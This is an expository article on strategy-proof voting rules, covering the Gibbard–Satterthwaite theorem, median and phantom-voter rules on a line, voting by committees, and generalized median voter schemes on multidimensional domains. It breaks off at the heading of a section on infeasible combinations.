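# Strategy-proof voting on multidimensional and lattice-structured preference domains

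## What does strategy-proofness demand, and which rules meet it on a line?

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting a preference. The concept comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a single decision. Its best-known negative result, from the 1970s, is that only dictatorships are strategy-proof when three or more outcomes are possible and voters may hold any preferences. Much of the research since then has studied exceptions. If the outcomes lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an outcome less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction, then choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof, and so is a large family of related rules. Economists have since extended that family to decisions with several parts and to more abstract arrangements of outcomes, such as trees and lattices.

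### Rules, preferences and manipulation

A group of n voters chooses from a set of outcomes. Each voter has a preference, which is a ranking that compares any two outcomes consistently, so a voter who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A profile lists one preference for each voter. A social choice function, or rule, assigns one outcome to every profile, and its domain is the set of preferences that a voter may have. For example, plurality voting with a fixed tie-break selects the outcome that the most voters rank first.

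A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get an outcome they truly prefer by misreporting their preference, whatever the other voters report. A single profile at which one voter gains by misreporting is enough to disqualify a rule. Under a strategy-proof rule, voters don't need to predict how others will vote in order to decide what to report.

Plurality is not strategy-proof. Suppose two voters rank three outcomes ABC, two rank them BAC, a fifth ranks them CBA, and ties are broken alphabetically. If all five vote truthfully, A beats B on the tie-break. If the fifth voter instead ranks B first, B wins by three votes to two, and that voter prefers B to A.

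Some other properties come up often. In the examples below, three committee members choose a budget between 0 and 10, and each has one favourite amount, called their peak.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Onto | Every outcome is the result at some profile | The median of the three peaks is onto, since three peaks at 7 give 7; the rule "always 4" is not |
| Peaks-only | The outcome depends only on the voters' peaks | The median stays the same whether a member with peak 5 prefers 3 to 8 or 8 to 3 |
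| Anonymous | The outcome does not change when voters swap preferences | The median is anonymous; "take member 1's peak" is not |
| Efficient | No other outcome is at least as good for every voter and better for some | "Always 4" is inefficient when all three peaks are at 7 |
| Dictatorial | One voter, the dictator, always gets their best outcome among those the rule can produce | "Take member 1's peak" |

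Proofs often use a voter's option set, which is the set of outcomes that voter can produce by trying every report in the domain while the other voters' reports stay fixed. Under the median, if the other two members report 2 and 9, the third member's option set is everything from 2 to 9. The economist Salvador Barberà uses option sets to restate the definition of strategy-proofness in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when, at every profile, the outcome is the one each voter ranks highest in their own option set, so an honest report gets each voter the best outcome available given the others' reports.

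### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved the negative result. Suppose that voters may hold any preferences over the outcomes and that at least three different outcomes can result from the rule. If the rule is strategy-proof, it is dictatorial. (The theorem also falls out of a later and more general result about which properties of outcomes can hold together.)

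The condition on the number of outcomes matters because majority voting between two outcomes is strategy-proof and has no dictator. A voter's only alternative to supporting the outcome they prefer is supporting the one they like less. A group could therefore always avoid the theorem by discarding all but two outcomes before it votes, but this seldom helps much.

A more useful way out is to relax the assumption that voters may have any preferences. Strategy-proofness is a list of conditions, one for each combination of a voter's true preference, a possible lie and the other voters' reports. Removing preferences from the domain removes the conditions that mention them and adds no new ones. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, explain in game-theoretic terms that a smaller domain leaves voters with fewer strategies,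 and honesty can become a dominant strategy (best whatever the others do) where it was not before. It is hard to find a restriction that real voters plausibly satisfy and that leaves room for rules better than dictatorship.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) traces the first and most famous restriction on voters' preferences to Duncan Black in 1948. Black was studying majority voting, which can produce cycles. If three voters rank three outcomes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Black considered outcomes on a single axis, with voters who prefer values close to their favourite. Under this restriction, such cycles cannot occur, and there are rules that no voter can manipulate.

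### Single-peaked preferences, the median and the mean

A preference over outcomes on a line is single-peaked if it has a unique best outcome, called the peak, and outcomes on each side of the peak get worse with distance from it. In symbols, x is better than y whenever y < x ≤ peak or peak ≤ x < y.

The definition does not restrict how a voter compares outcomes on opposite sides of the peak. A committee member with peak 5 must rank 6 above 8 and 4 above 3, but may rank 8 above 4 or 4 above 8. Single-peakedness is therefore weaker than the assumption that voters care only about distance from the peak. It is still a severe restriction, since only 16 of the 120 strict rankings of five outcomes are single-peaked for a given order of the outcomes. Arribillaga and Massó list cases where it is natural, including the site of a public facility, the temperature of a room and an income tax rate. It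 would fail for a voter who prefers funding a project in full or not at all to funding it in part.

On this domain, the median of an odd number of peaks is strategy-proof. Let m be the median when some voter reports honestly. If m is that voter's peak, the voter cannot gain by misreporting. Suppose the peak lies below m. Any other report at or below m leaves the median unchanged, because at least half the reports are still at or below m and at least half are still at or above it. A report above m either leaves the median unchanged or raises it. The voter can therefore only obtain m or an outcome above it, and a voter with single-peaked preferences and a peak below m prefers m to any outcome above it. The same argument applies in reverse when the peak is above m.

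The mean is not strategy-proof. If the peaks are 2, 5 and 9, the mean is 16/3, or about 5.33, and each member can bring it closer to their own peak by lying. The member with peak 5 can report 4 and get exactly 5. The member with peak 9 can report 10 and raise the result to 5.67, and the member with peak 2 can report 0 and lower it to 4.67. The option set of the member with peak 5 runs from 11/3 to 7, which includes 5, but an honest report yields 5.33. Exaggerating a report moves the mean, but it doesn't change the median as long as the report stays on the same side of it.

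With an odd number of voters, the median is also the Condorcet winner, the outcome that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. Against any lower outcome, everyone whose peak is at or above the median prefers the median, and those voters are a majority. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, derive the median without assuming strategy-proofness. They consider rules that may return several outcomes, and require that no chosen outcome could lose a majority vote to an unchosen one under any preferences compatible with the observed peaks. Only the median satisfies this requirement while also being efficient and insensitive to changes in the most extreme peaks, whereas strategy-proofness alone allows many other rules.

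### Moulin's phantom voters

In 1980, Hervé Moulin proved that a peaks-only rule on the domain of all single-peaked preferences is anonymous and strategy-proof if and only if it selects the median of the n voters' peaks and n + 1 fixed votes, which may be anywhere on the line. Kim Border and James Jordan later interpreted the fixed votes as the peaks of "phantom" voters, a term still in use.

The designer of such a rule can choose only the positions of the phantoms, but this choice allows many different rules. If n is odd, placing half the phantoms at each end of the line gives the ordinary median, because they cancel out. If all the phantoms are at 4, the outcome is always 4. With k phantoms at the top of the line and the rest at the bottom, the outcome is the k-th lowest peak, so the family includes the rules that pick the smallest and the largest peak.

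One direction of the theorem follows from the proof for the plain median, which still applies to the enlarged list of votes because the phantoms are fixed. The other direction requires recovering the phantoms from a rule known only to be anonymous, peaks-only and strategy-proof. Assume for simplicity that the line has a lowest and a highest outcome. As Arribillaga and Massó explain, the phantoms can then be found from the outcomes at extreme profiles. Let cₖ be the outcome when k voters have their peak at the top and the other n − k at the bottom. By anonymity, it does not matter which voters these are, so there are n + 1 such values, c₀ to cₙ.

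A property called uncompromisingness links extreme profiles to ordinary ones. Under this property, a voter whose peak lies below the outcome cannot change the outcome by reporting an even lower peak. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, define strategy-proofness as a version of this property for rules that depend only on voters' peaks. To see why it holds, let the voter's peak be p and the outcome be x > p, and suppose that reporting q < p changes the outcome to y.

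- If y is below x, then some single-peaked preference with peak p ranks y above x. The rule is peaks-only, so a voter with that preference faces the same two outcomes and gains by reporting q.
- If y is above x, then a voter whose true peak is q gains by reporting p, since x is nearer to q on the same side.

Strategy-proofness rules out both cases, so y equals x. The same reasoning applies to peaks above the outcome. The second case also shows that the outcome cannot rise when a voter lowers their report to the bottom of the line.

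We finish the proof by counting. At a profile with outcome x, suppose h voters have peaks above x, l have peaks below x, and e have peaks at x. If the h voters move their peaks to the top and the l voters move theirs to the bottom, the outcome is still x. If the e voters then move to the bottom as well, the outcome cannot rise, so c_h is at most x. If they move to the top instead, it cannot fall, so c_{h+e} is at least x. Hence l + e peaks and at least h + 1 phantoms lie at or below x, for a total of at least n + 1 of the 2n + 1 peaks and phantoms. By the same count, at least n + 1 lie at or above x, so x is the median.

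For an efficient rule, n − 1 phantoms suffice. The possible outcomes range from the lowest phantom to the highest, so an onto rule must have one phantom at each end of the line. These two cancel, leaving the median of n peaks and n − 1 phantoms. Since the real voters outnumber the phantoms, at least one peak lies at or below the outcome and at least one at or above it, so any move away from the outcome makes some voter worse off. On a line, every strategy-proof rule that is onto is therefore efficient. Jennings and colleagues prove this without assuming anonymity.

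### Phantoms as quotas

If both phantoms are at 4 in the earlier committee with peaks 2, 5 and 9, the five votes in order are 2, 4, 4, 5 and 9, and the outcome is 4. Without phantoms it would be 5.

To see the phantoms' effect, we can break the decision into yes-or-no questions of the form "should the budget be at least w?". With n voters and n − 1 phantoms, the answer is yes when at least n of the 2n − 1 votes lie at or above w. A phantom at 4 always counts as a yes if w is 4 or less, and as a no otherwise. The number of real voters needed to pass "at least w" is therefore n minus the number of phantoms at or above w.

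In the example, one member is enough to secure any level up to 4, and every level above 4 needs all three. Only two members want at least 5, so the budget stays at 4. This makes 4 a status quo that the budget leaves only if all three members want to move it in the same direction, and then it moves only to the peak nearest 4. Peaks at 6, 7 and 9, for instance, give 6. The ordinary median has phantoms at 0 and 10, so every level above 0 needs two of the three members. With phantoms at 4 and 8, levels up to 4 need one member, levels above 4 and up to 8 need two, and levels above 8 need all three.

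These requirements are quotas. A claim is accepted when the share of voters who support it exceeds its quota, except that a quota of 1 means unanimity. The ordinary median has a quota of one half at every w. Every anonymous strategy-proof rule on the line amounts to a schedule of quotas that never fall as w rises.

Jennings and colleagues draw the schedule as a "grading curve", which can be used for electorates of any size. The outcome is the highest level w at which the share of voters with peaks at or above w reaches the height of the curve. A straight line from 0 to 1 corresponds to evenly spaced phantoms, so a budget of 3 out of 10 needs the support of 30% of voters and a budget of 7 needs 70%. If one of three members votes 10 and the other two vote 0, the outcome is 10/3, which equals the mean. Jennings and colleagues show that this is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional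 in this way. It is probably the best option for anyone who likes the mean but wants a rule that voters cannot manipulate, although the two can differ when peaks lie in the interior. With peaks at 2, 5 and 9, the outcome is 5, while the mean is 5.33.

### Rules that treat voters differently

Moulin also covered rules without anonymity. Each coalition S of voters, including the empty one, gets a fixed value a(S) on the line, and a larger coalition never has a higher value than a smaller one inside it. For every coalition, take the larger of a(S) and the highest peak among its members. The outcome is the smallest of the resulting numbers:

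outcome = min over all S of max{a(S), highest peak in S}.

For the empty coalition the term is just a(∅). A coalition S can keep the outcome from exceeding a(S), whatever the others report. If all its members report peaks at or below a(S), the term for S equals a(S), and the outcome is the minimum of all the terms. There are 2ⁿ of these values, one for each coalition. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows how the phantom theorem follows. Under anonymity a(S) can depend only on the size of S, so only n + 1 values remain, and these are the phantoms.

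A two-voter rule of Barberà's gives the voters unequal power. On the line from 0 to 10, let a({1}) = 3 and a({2}) = 7, with a(∅) = 10 and a({1,2}) = 0. If voter 1's peak lies between 3 and 7, it is the outcome regardless of voter 2's peak. If voter 1's peak is 9, the outcome is the median of 9, 7 and voter 2's peak, so voter 2 can lower it to 7 but no further. If voter 1's peak is 1, voter 2 can raise the outcome as far as 3. If the middle zone were widened to the whole line, voter 1 would be a dictator.

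Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti gave a third description of the same rules in 1993. For each level w, it lists the winning coalitions for "at least w", which are the groups whose support is enough to bring the outcome up to w or higher. The outcome is the highest w for which the voters with peaks at or above w form a winning coalition. In the two-voter example, voter 1 alone wins for every level up to 7, voter 2 alone wins only for levels up to 3, and levels above 7 require both voters. In general, a coalition S wins for "at least w" exactly when the value a of the voters outside S is w or more.

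Two conditions keep such lists coherent. Adding voters to a winning coalition must leave it winning, and a coalition that wins for "at least 7" must also win for "at least 5". Without the second condition, the votes could approve "at least 7" and reject "at least 5", which no budget can satisfy. On a line, no other inconsistency can arise. The description by winning coalitions carries over most readily to decisions with several parts.

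### Is the peaks-only assumption needed?

Moulin assumed that rules depend only on peaks, which excludes some strategy-proof rules that use the rest of each ranking too. Arribillaga and Massó give the example of a vote between the two ends of the line, 0 and 10. The rule chooses 0 if at least as many members prefer 0 to 10 as the reverse, and 10 otherwise. It is anonymous, and nobody can gain by lying because there are only two possible outcomes. But two members with the same peak at 5 may disagree about 0 and 10, so the peaks do not determine the result, and no set of phantoms reproduces the rule.

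The trouble comes from the gap between the two outcomes. On an interval without gaps, a single-peaked voter's best available outcome is the point nearest the peak, so the peak alone identifies it. Across a gap, the voter may have to compare outcomes on opposite sides of the peak, and the peak doesn't determine which one the voter prefers. Barberà and Matthew Jackson noticed a connection of this kind in 1994, and Weymark makes it exact. On the domain of all single-peaked preferences, a strategy-proof rule is peaks-only if and only if the outcomes it can produce form an interval of the available ones. An onto rule can produce all of them, so for onto rules strategy-proofness implies Moulin's peaks-only assumption.

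## Which rules are strategy-proof when a decision has several parts?

A group may have to settle several questions at once, as when a committee sets both a budget and a closing time, or decides which of ten applicants to admit. The description of rules by winning coalitions extends to such decisions if each part gets its own vote, with its own winning coalitions. When voters' opinions about the different parts are independent enough, every strategy-proof onto rule has this form.

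### Voting by committees

Suppose a council must decide which of K projects to fund. An outcome is a set of projects, so there are 2ᴷ outcomes. With two projects, 11 means the council funds both, 10 only the first, 01 only the second, and 00 neither.

A preference over sets of projects is separable if the voter's opinion of each project does not depend on which other projects go ahead. Each project is then either good for the voter, so that adding it to any set that lacks it makes the set better, or bad, so that adding it makes the set worse. The voter's peak is the set of all projects they consider good, so it works like a ballot marked yes or no on each project.

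A preference is additive if the voter attaches a positive or negative value to each project and ranks sets by their total value. Every additive preference is separable, but with three or more projects, some separable preferences are not additive. For example, a voter who likes a library, a pool and a park may prefer the library to the pool, but prefer the pool and park together to the library and park together. This preference is separable because adding any project still improves the set. It is not additive because the park would add the same value to both sets, and so could not reverse their order. Separability is still a strong restriction. With three projects, only 384 of the 40,320 strict rankings are separable, and 96 of those are additive.

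Voting by committees treats each voter's peak as a ballot and holds a separate vote on each project. Each project has a "committee", which here means a list of winning coalitions, not a group of people. The project passes if the voters who say yes form a winning coalition. As on the line, a winning coalition must stay winning when more voters join it. For an onto rule, the whole electorate must also be winning, and the empty coalition must not be.

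With three voters, 18 different committees are possible:

| What a project needs in order to pass | Versions |
|---|---|
| The support of one particular voter | 3 |
| The support of both of two particular voters | 3 |
| The support of at least one of two particular voters | 3 |
| The support of one particular voter and at least one of the others | 3 |
| The support of one particular voter, or of both the others | 3 |
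| At least one vote | 1 |
| At least two votes | 1 |
| All three votes | 1 |

Different projects may have different committees, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 rules for two projects. Nine of these are anonymous, since an anonymous rule can require one, two or three votes for each project. Only three are dictatorships, in which the same voter decides both projects.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou proved in *Voting by Committees* (1991) that, on the domain of all separable preferences, a rule is onto and strategy-proof if and only if it is voting by committees. They did not assume that the rule is anonymous or that it depends only on voters' peaks.

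No voter can manipulate these rules. Once the ballots of all voters but one are fixed, each project is either already settled or decided by the remaining voter's yes or no. An honest ballot gets that voter their preferred answer on every project they can decide, so a dishonest ballot can only change some of those answers to ones they don't want. Because the voter's preferences are separable, undoing these changes one project at a time improves the outcome at each step, so the honest outcome is at least as good as the dishonest one.

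### Why strategy-proofness forces separate votes

The converse is harder to prove because an onto rule could base the library decision on voters' opinions about the pool, or on how they rank sets far from their peaks. We need to show that voters can manipulate any such rule.

The main tool is a test for when a change in one voter's preference leaves the outcome unchanged. If the outcome is y and no alternative moves from below y to above it in that voter's ranking, the outcome stays y. Suppose it changed to z instead. The old preference must have ranked z below y, since otherwise a voter who held it would have gained by reporting the new one. The new preference then also ranks z below y, so a voter who holds it would gain by reporting the old one, which strategy-proofness rules out.

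If every voter's peak is y, the rule therefore chooses y. Since the rule is onto, some profile produces y. If we replace the preferences in that profile one by one with any that peak at y, no alternative rises above y in any voter's ranking, so y remains the outcome.

Suppose a profile has outcome y. We give every voter a new preference that keeps their opinion of the library, agrees with y about all the other projects, and treats the library as the least important project. Voters whose opinion of the library matches y now have y as their peak. The others rank only one outcome above y, the one that differs from y on the library alone, and by separability they already ranked it above y. No outcome has moved from below y to above it in any voter's ranking, so the outcome is still y.

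A project therefore passes if everyone supports it. Suppose everyone supported the library but y left it out. The new preferences would then all have the same peak, y with the library added, and the rule would have to choose that unanimous peak instead of y. For the same reason, a project fails if everyone opposes it.

It also follows that when voters agree about everything except the library, whether it is built depends only on who supports it. The other projects are decided as agreed. Any two profiles with the same library supporters and the same agreed plan lead to the same new profile, so they have the same outcome.

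The agreed plan for the other projects does not matter either. Suppose every voter considers the library the most important project and they all agree about the rest. Now switch the voters one at a time to a different plan for the rest, keeping their opinions of the library fixed. If a switch changed the decision on the library, the voter who switched would dislike the decision either before or after, and could reverse it by making the other report. A strategy-proof rule does not allow this, so the same group of supporters succeeds or fails under both plans. We have already seen that any profile can be converted, without changing the outcome, into one where voters disagree only about the library. The decision on the library therefore depends only on who supports it, at every profile.

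The last step is to check that an extra vote for the library never causes it to be rejected. If it did, some voter who wanted the library above all else would pretend to oppose it.

The new preferences in this proof are all lexicographic, so the voter compares two sets by the most important project on which they differ. Lexicographic preferences are additive (for example, three projects could have values 4, 2 and 1). The theorem therefore still holds if every voter's preference is additive, even though additive preferences are a small minority of the separable ones.

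### Projects that depend on each other

Separability fails when projects complement or replace each other. Suppose the council is considering a bridge and the road that leads to it, and one member thinks each is a waste of money without the other. If the first digit stands for the bridge and the second for the road, this member ranks 11 first, then 00, 10 and 01. The other two members have peaks at 10 and 00, and each project needs a majority.

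If the first member votes honestly for both projects, the bridge gets two votes and the road gets one, so the outcome is 10. If the member votes against both, the bridge gets only one vote, and the outcome is 00, which the member prefers. The member's vote decides whether the bridge is built, but whether the member wants the bridge depends on whether the road is built. The member cannot express this on a ballot with one yes or no for each project.

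The lie is risky, though. If the other two peaks were 10 and 01, an honest ballot would give this member 11, their favourite, while the same lie would give 00. When voters may have any preference with a unique best outcome, voting by quotas and generalized medians still produce an outcome at every profile, but they are no longer strategy-proof. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much a voter on this larger domain has to know about the others to manipulate safely. In the bridge example, knowing that the road will fail would be enough.

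### Generalized median voter schemes

Most decisions with several parts offer more than two options for each part. Suppose a library's three trustees choose a book budget and a number of weekly evening hours, each from 0 to 10. The outcomes form a grid, and each trustee has a peak, the outcome they like best, such as (5, 4), a budget of 5 with 4 evening hours.

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, extended single-peakedness to such grids. They call a preference multidimensional single-peaked if it has a unique peak and ranks y above z whenever y lies in the smallest box containing both z and the peak. This means that y lies between z and the peak, inclusive, on every coordinate. A trustee with peak (5, 4) must prefer (4, 5) to (3, 7), but may rank (6, 4) and (3, 7) either way, since budgets of 6 and 3 lie on opposite sides of 5.

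Preferences of this kind need not be separable. With 4 evening hours, this trustee may prefer a budget of 6 to one of 3, but with 8 evening hours they may prefer 3 to 6, perhaps because long hours already cost so much. However, a budget of 5 must remain their favorite whatever the hours.

A generalized median voter scheme uses the voters' peaks and treats each coordinate as a separate line. Each coordinate has its own lists of winning coalitions for "at least w", which work as they do on a single line. The lists for different coordinates need not be related.

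The oil companies of the Iranian Consortium used a rule like this for a single coordinate, as Border and Jordan (1981) report in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*. From 1954, the companies voted each year on Iran's total oil output, with each company's vote weighted by its fixed share of that output. The consortium adopted the highest level for which companies holding at least 70% of the shares had voted for that level or more. A coalition was therefore winning at every level if its members held at least 70% of the shares.

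For a two-coordinate example, let the trustees' peaks be (2, 6), (5, 9) and (9, 3). They set the budget at the median of their budget peaks. For evening hours, any one trustee can secure a level up to 4, but a higher level requires all three.

| | Trustee 1 | Trustee 2 | Trustee 3 | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 2 | 5 | 9 | Two trustees needed at every level above 0 | 5 |
| Evening hours | 6 | 9 | 3 | One needed up to 4, three above 4 | 4 |

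The outcome is (5, 4), which is not the peak of any trustee. Trustee 3 wants a larger budget and shorter hours. If the other two reports stay fixed, trustee 3 can get any budget from 2 to 5 and any number of hours from 4 to 6, in any combination. Of these outcomes, (5, 4) is the closest to trustee 3's peak, (9, 3), on both coordinates. It lies in the box between that peak and every other available outcome, so trustee 3 likes it best.

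The same reasoning works for every generalized median voter scheme. A voter's option set is a box, because the voter can choose independently from a range of results on each coordinate. An honest report produces the point in the box nearest to the voter's peak on every coordinate. Any multidimensional single-peaked preference with that peak ranks this point above the rest of the box, so the voter cannot gain by lying.

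Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved the converse, that every onto, strategy-proof rule on the domain of these preferences is a generalized median voter scheme. With one coordinate, the theorem gives the one-dimensional rules described by winning coalitions. With two options on each coordinate, multidimensional single-peakedness is the same as separability, and the theorem becomes the one about voting by committees.

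If the rule is also anonymous, each coordinate has its own set of phantoms. *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions* (2026) applies this fact to a planning problem. It shows that the agents' preferences are single-peaked in two dimensions, though not on a line, so every anonymous strategy-proof mechanism for the problem takes a median with phantoms in each coordinate.

### A voting rule as a group preference

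Barberà and colleagues described strategy-proofness on the grid in another way, using Arrowian social welfare functions, which combine voters' preferences into a group preference. A voting rule normally produces only an outcome, but if we identify each single-peaked preference with its peak, a rule that turns n peaks into one point also turns n preferences into a group preference, whose peak is the chosen point. The rule is strategy-proof if and only if this social welfare function satisfies a monotonicity condition.

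The idea is clearest for neighbouring points, such as (5, 4) and (6, 4), which have budgets of 5 and 6 and the same hours, 4. A trustee whose peak has a budget of 6 or more prefers (6, 4), and every other trustee prefers (5, 4). The group preference likewise ranks (6, 4) higher exactly when the rule selects a budget of at least 6. If the group preference ranks (6, 4) higher and the peaks then change, monotonicity requires it to keep that ranking as long as every trustee who preferred (6, 4) still does.

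Generalized median voter schemes pass this test because a winning coalition cannot become losing by gaining members. Conversely, if a rule passes the test for every pair of neighbours, its decision on "at least 6" can depend only on which trustees want at least 6, and more support can never turn a yes into a no. A list of winning coalitions can therefore describe that decision.

The condition resembles a requirement in Arrow's theorem that the group's ranking of two outcomes depend only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow showed that when voters may have any preferences, only dictatorships satisfy that requirement along with a few mild ones. But on a grid with single-peaked preferences, it is compatible with taking the median on each coordinate.

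### Why rules split by coordinate

A rule splits by coordinate, or is decomposable, if the result on each coordinate depends only on the voters' preferences about that coordinate. Splitting makes a rule easy to run, since a council can vote on the coordinates in any order or on different days. All of the theorems above prove that the rules split instead of assuming it.

Border and Jordan (1983) proved the first theorem of this kind, for outcomes that can be any point in m-dimensional Euclidean space. They assumed that preferences are separable and star-shaped. A preference is separable if the voter's ranking of two values on one coordinate does not depend on the other coordinates. It is star-shaped if the voter becomes better off as the outcome moves in a straight line towards their ideal point. Border and Jordan showed that an onto rule is strategy-proof on this domain if and only if it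 consists of one strategy-proof, onto rule for each coordinate. The coordinate rules are those that Moulin had found on the line, and the proof does not need his assumption that rules depend only on peaks.

The proof follows the same plan as the one above for the library, but in continuous space lexicographic preferences are not continuous, since a tiny change on the most important coordinate can outweigh a huge change on all the others. Border and Jordan use quadratic preferences instead. A voter with ideal point p suffers a loss of a₁(x₁ − p₁)² + … + aₘ(xₘ − pₘ)² at the point x, where the weights a₁ to aₘ are positive. A coordinate with a very small weight corresponds to the least important project. The outcome may now move a little when preferences change, but the movement approaches zero as the weight does. They first prove the theorem for these quadratic preferences and then extend it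 to all separable star-shaped ones.

Border and Jordan also show that a strategy-proof onto rule on the line must be a dictatorship if it is differentiable everywhere. The median is not, because it has kinks at the points where it passes from one voter's peak to another's. In several dimensions, a differentiable strategy-proof onto rule gives each coordinate to a dictator, though different coordinates may have different dictators.

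Multidimensional single-peakedness allows some preferences that are not separable, so it is less obvious why rules should split on that domain. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, give a short argument for continuous space. It covers any box-shaped set of outcomes. (If the feasible outcomes do not form a box, separate votes can select an impossible combination.)

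If a rule is strategy-proof for all multidimensional single-peaked preferences, then by Border and Jordan's theorem it is a generalized median voter scheme when all voters have separable star-shaped preferences. Suppose that replacing one voter's preference with a non-separable one that has the same peak changes the outcome from y to z.

- If y is not in the box between the peak and z, some separable preference with that peak ranks z above y. A voter with this separable preference also gets y by being honest, since the scheme depends only on peaks, and would gain by reporting the non-separable preference.
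- If y is in that box, the non-separable preference ranks y above z, so a voter who holds it would gain by reporting the separable one.

Both cases contradict strategy-proofness, so the outcome cannot change. Replacing the other voters' preferences one at a time shows that the same scheme applies to the whole domain.

### How much variety the domain needs

The library proof needed voters for whom the library mattered most and voters for whom it mattered least. If the domain lacks this variety, other rules can be strategy-proof too. Suppose that a town is deciding on a library and a playground, and that every voter cares more about the library. The library needs two of three votes. The playground needs two votes if the library passes and all three if it doesn't. This rule does not split, since support for the library can help the playground pass, but it is still strategy-proof. A false vote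 on the library either leaves the library result unchanged or turns it against the voter, and no voter would accept a worse result on the library for a better one on the playground. Once the library result is settled, an honest vote on the playground is best.

The rule is not strategy-proof if voters may care more about the playground than the library. Suppose one voter wants both projects, another wants neither, and the third wants only the playground but would rather have both than neither. If everyone votes honestly, the library gets one vote and fails, the playground gets only two of the three votes it needs, and the town builds nothing. If the third voter also votes for the library, both projects pass, and this voter is better off.

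Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, turned this need for variety into a general condition. They allow any number of options on each component and assume strict, separable preferences. If the domain is varied enough, every onto strategy-proof rule splits into a separate rule for each component. Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, loosely describe the condition as requiring sufficiently many lexicographic separable preferences. The library proof shows why these preferences matter, and it extends to components with many options if each lexicographic preference also keeps the voter's old ranking of the options on the component in question.

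Le Breton and Sen's theorem does not assume single-peakedness, so it does not specify the form of each component's rule. If a component has at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and one voter must dictate the choice on that component. If preferences on the component are single-peaked, its rule can be any of the median-like rules on a line. Le Breton and Sen also consider preferences that are separable only between certain groups of components, with different groupings for different voters.

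In *Strategy-proof social choice with continuous separable preferences* (1999), Le Breton and John Weymark studied continuous preferences, which cannot be lexicographic. According to Chatterji and Zeng, this paper introduced top-separability, a weaker condition than separability. A preference is top-separable if changing any one component to its value at the peak always makes the outcome better, whatever the other components are. The condition does not restrict how the voter compares two values that both differ from the peak. All separable preferences and all multidimensional single-peaked preferences are top-separable.

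When preferences are not separable, a voter's preference about one component can vary with the others, so it isn't obvious how to define it. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, like Le Breton and Weymark, avoided the problem by proving first that the rule depends only on peaks and then that this function of peaks splits. Chatterji and Zeng instead define the preference as the voter's ranking when the other components are held at their values at the voter's peak. They then look for domains on which every onto strategy-proof rule splits and any combination of onto strategy-proof component rules is itself strategy-proof. The first condition can fail if the domain has too few preferences, as in the example of the library and the playground. The second fails if the domain has too many, such as when all preferences are possible, because only dictatorships are then strategy-proof and a rule that gives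 different components to different dictators can be manipulated.

Chatterji and Zeng's answer covers finite grids and assumes that the domain has enough preferences, linked by small changes. The domains that work are those whose preferences are "multidimensional hybrid". They illustrate the term with a region that must place several public facilities, such as a sports complex and a shopping mall, at stations along a railway. Residents compare rural stations by their position on the line. A metro connects all the stations in the central city, so city residents may rank those stations in any order.

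This freedom limits which rules are strategy-proof. For each facility with at least three possible urban sites, some voter must dictate the location whenever all the peaks for that facility are in the city. Outside the city, median-like rules remain possible. If no facility has an urban zone, the preferences are multidimensional single-peaked, and the rules are the generalized median voter schemes. If the urban zone covers the whole line, the preferences are the top-separable ones, and every facility with three or more possible sites has its own dictator.

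### When the best choice on one part depends on another

Border and Jordan found that their result no longer holds if quadratic preferences can include even a small interaction between coordinates, such as a term in (x₁ − p₁)(x₂ − p₂) in a voter's loss. The only strategy-proof onto rules on this larger domain are dictatorships, however small these terms are required to be.

Two voters are enough to see why. Suppose that Ann controls the first coordinate and Bob the second, which is strategy-proof when preferences are separable. (It is often inefficient.) Ann's ideal point is (5, 5), but the two coordinates are partial substitutes for her. Her loss at (x, y) is

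(x − 5)² + (y − 5)² + (x − 5)(y − 5),

so if the second coordinate is y, her best choice on the first is 5 − (y − 5)/2. Bob's ideal point is (7, 9), and his loss is his squared distance from it.

If Bob truthfully reports 9 for the second coordinate, Ann can obtain any point with y = 9 by reporting a suitable separable preference. Strategy-proofness therefore requires the rule to give her the best of these points, which is (3, 9), and Bob's loss is 16. If Bob reports 7 instead, Ann's best available point is (4, 7), and Bob's loss falls to 9 + 4 = 13. Bob can gain by lying because Ann's interaction term lets his report affect the first coordinate. If the rule ignored that term, Ann would have a reason to lie instead.

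Multidimensional single-peakedness also permits interactions between coordinates, but these don't undermine strategy-proofness because they never change the best value on any coordinate. The trustee with peak (5, 4) may rank budgets of 6 and 3 differently as the hours change, but always considers 5 best. Ann's best value on the first coordinate, by contrast, depends on the second, so her preference is not top-separable. Le Breton and Sen showed that, under their assumptions, no domain larger than the top-separable one admits a strategy-proof rule that is not a dictatorship.

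Whether a preference is separable also depends on the choice of coordinates. Border and Jordan point out that every quadratic preference becomes separable if we rotate the axes the right way. They suggest that in politics the rotated axes represent the issues as the voter perceives them. Suppose a council is setting two spending levels, and all its members judge a plan by total spending and by the gap between the two levels. Their preferences may well not be separable in the two amounts, but if they are separable in the total and the gap, the council can take the median of each. (If voters care only about straight-line distance, every choice of axes gives separable preferences, and some strategy-proof rules do not split along any of them.) This approach requires members to share the same axes. Border and Jordan's impossibility result, which excludes every rule except dictatorship, lets the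 axes differ between voters and also lets each voter's axes vary from one profile to another. They left open which of these causes the impossibility.

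## What changes when some combinations are infeasible?

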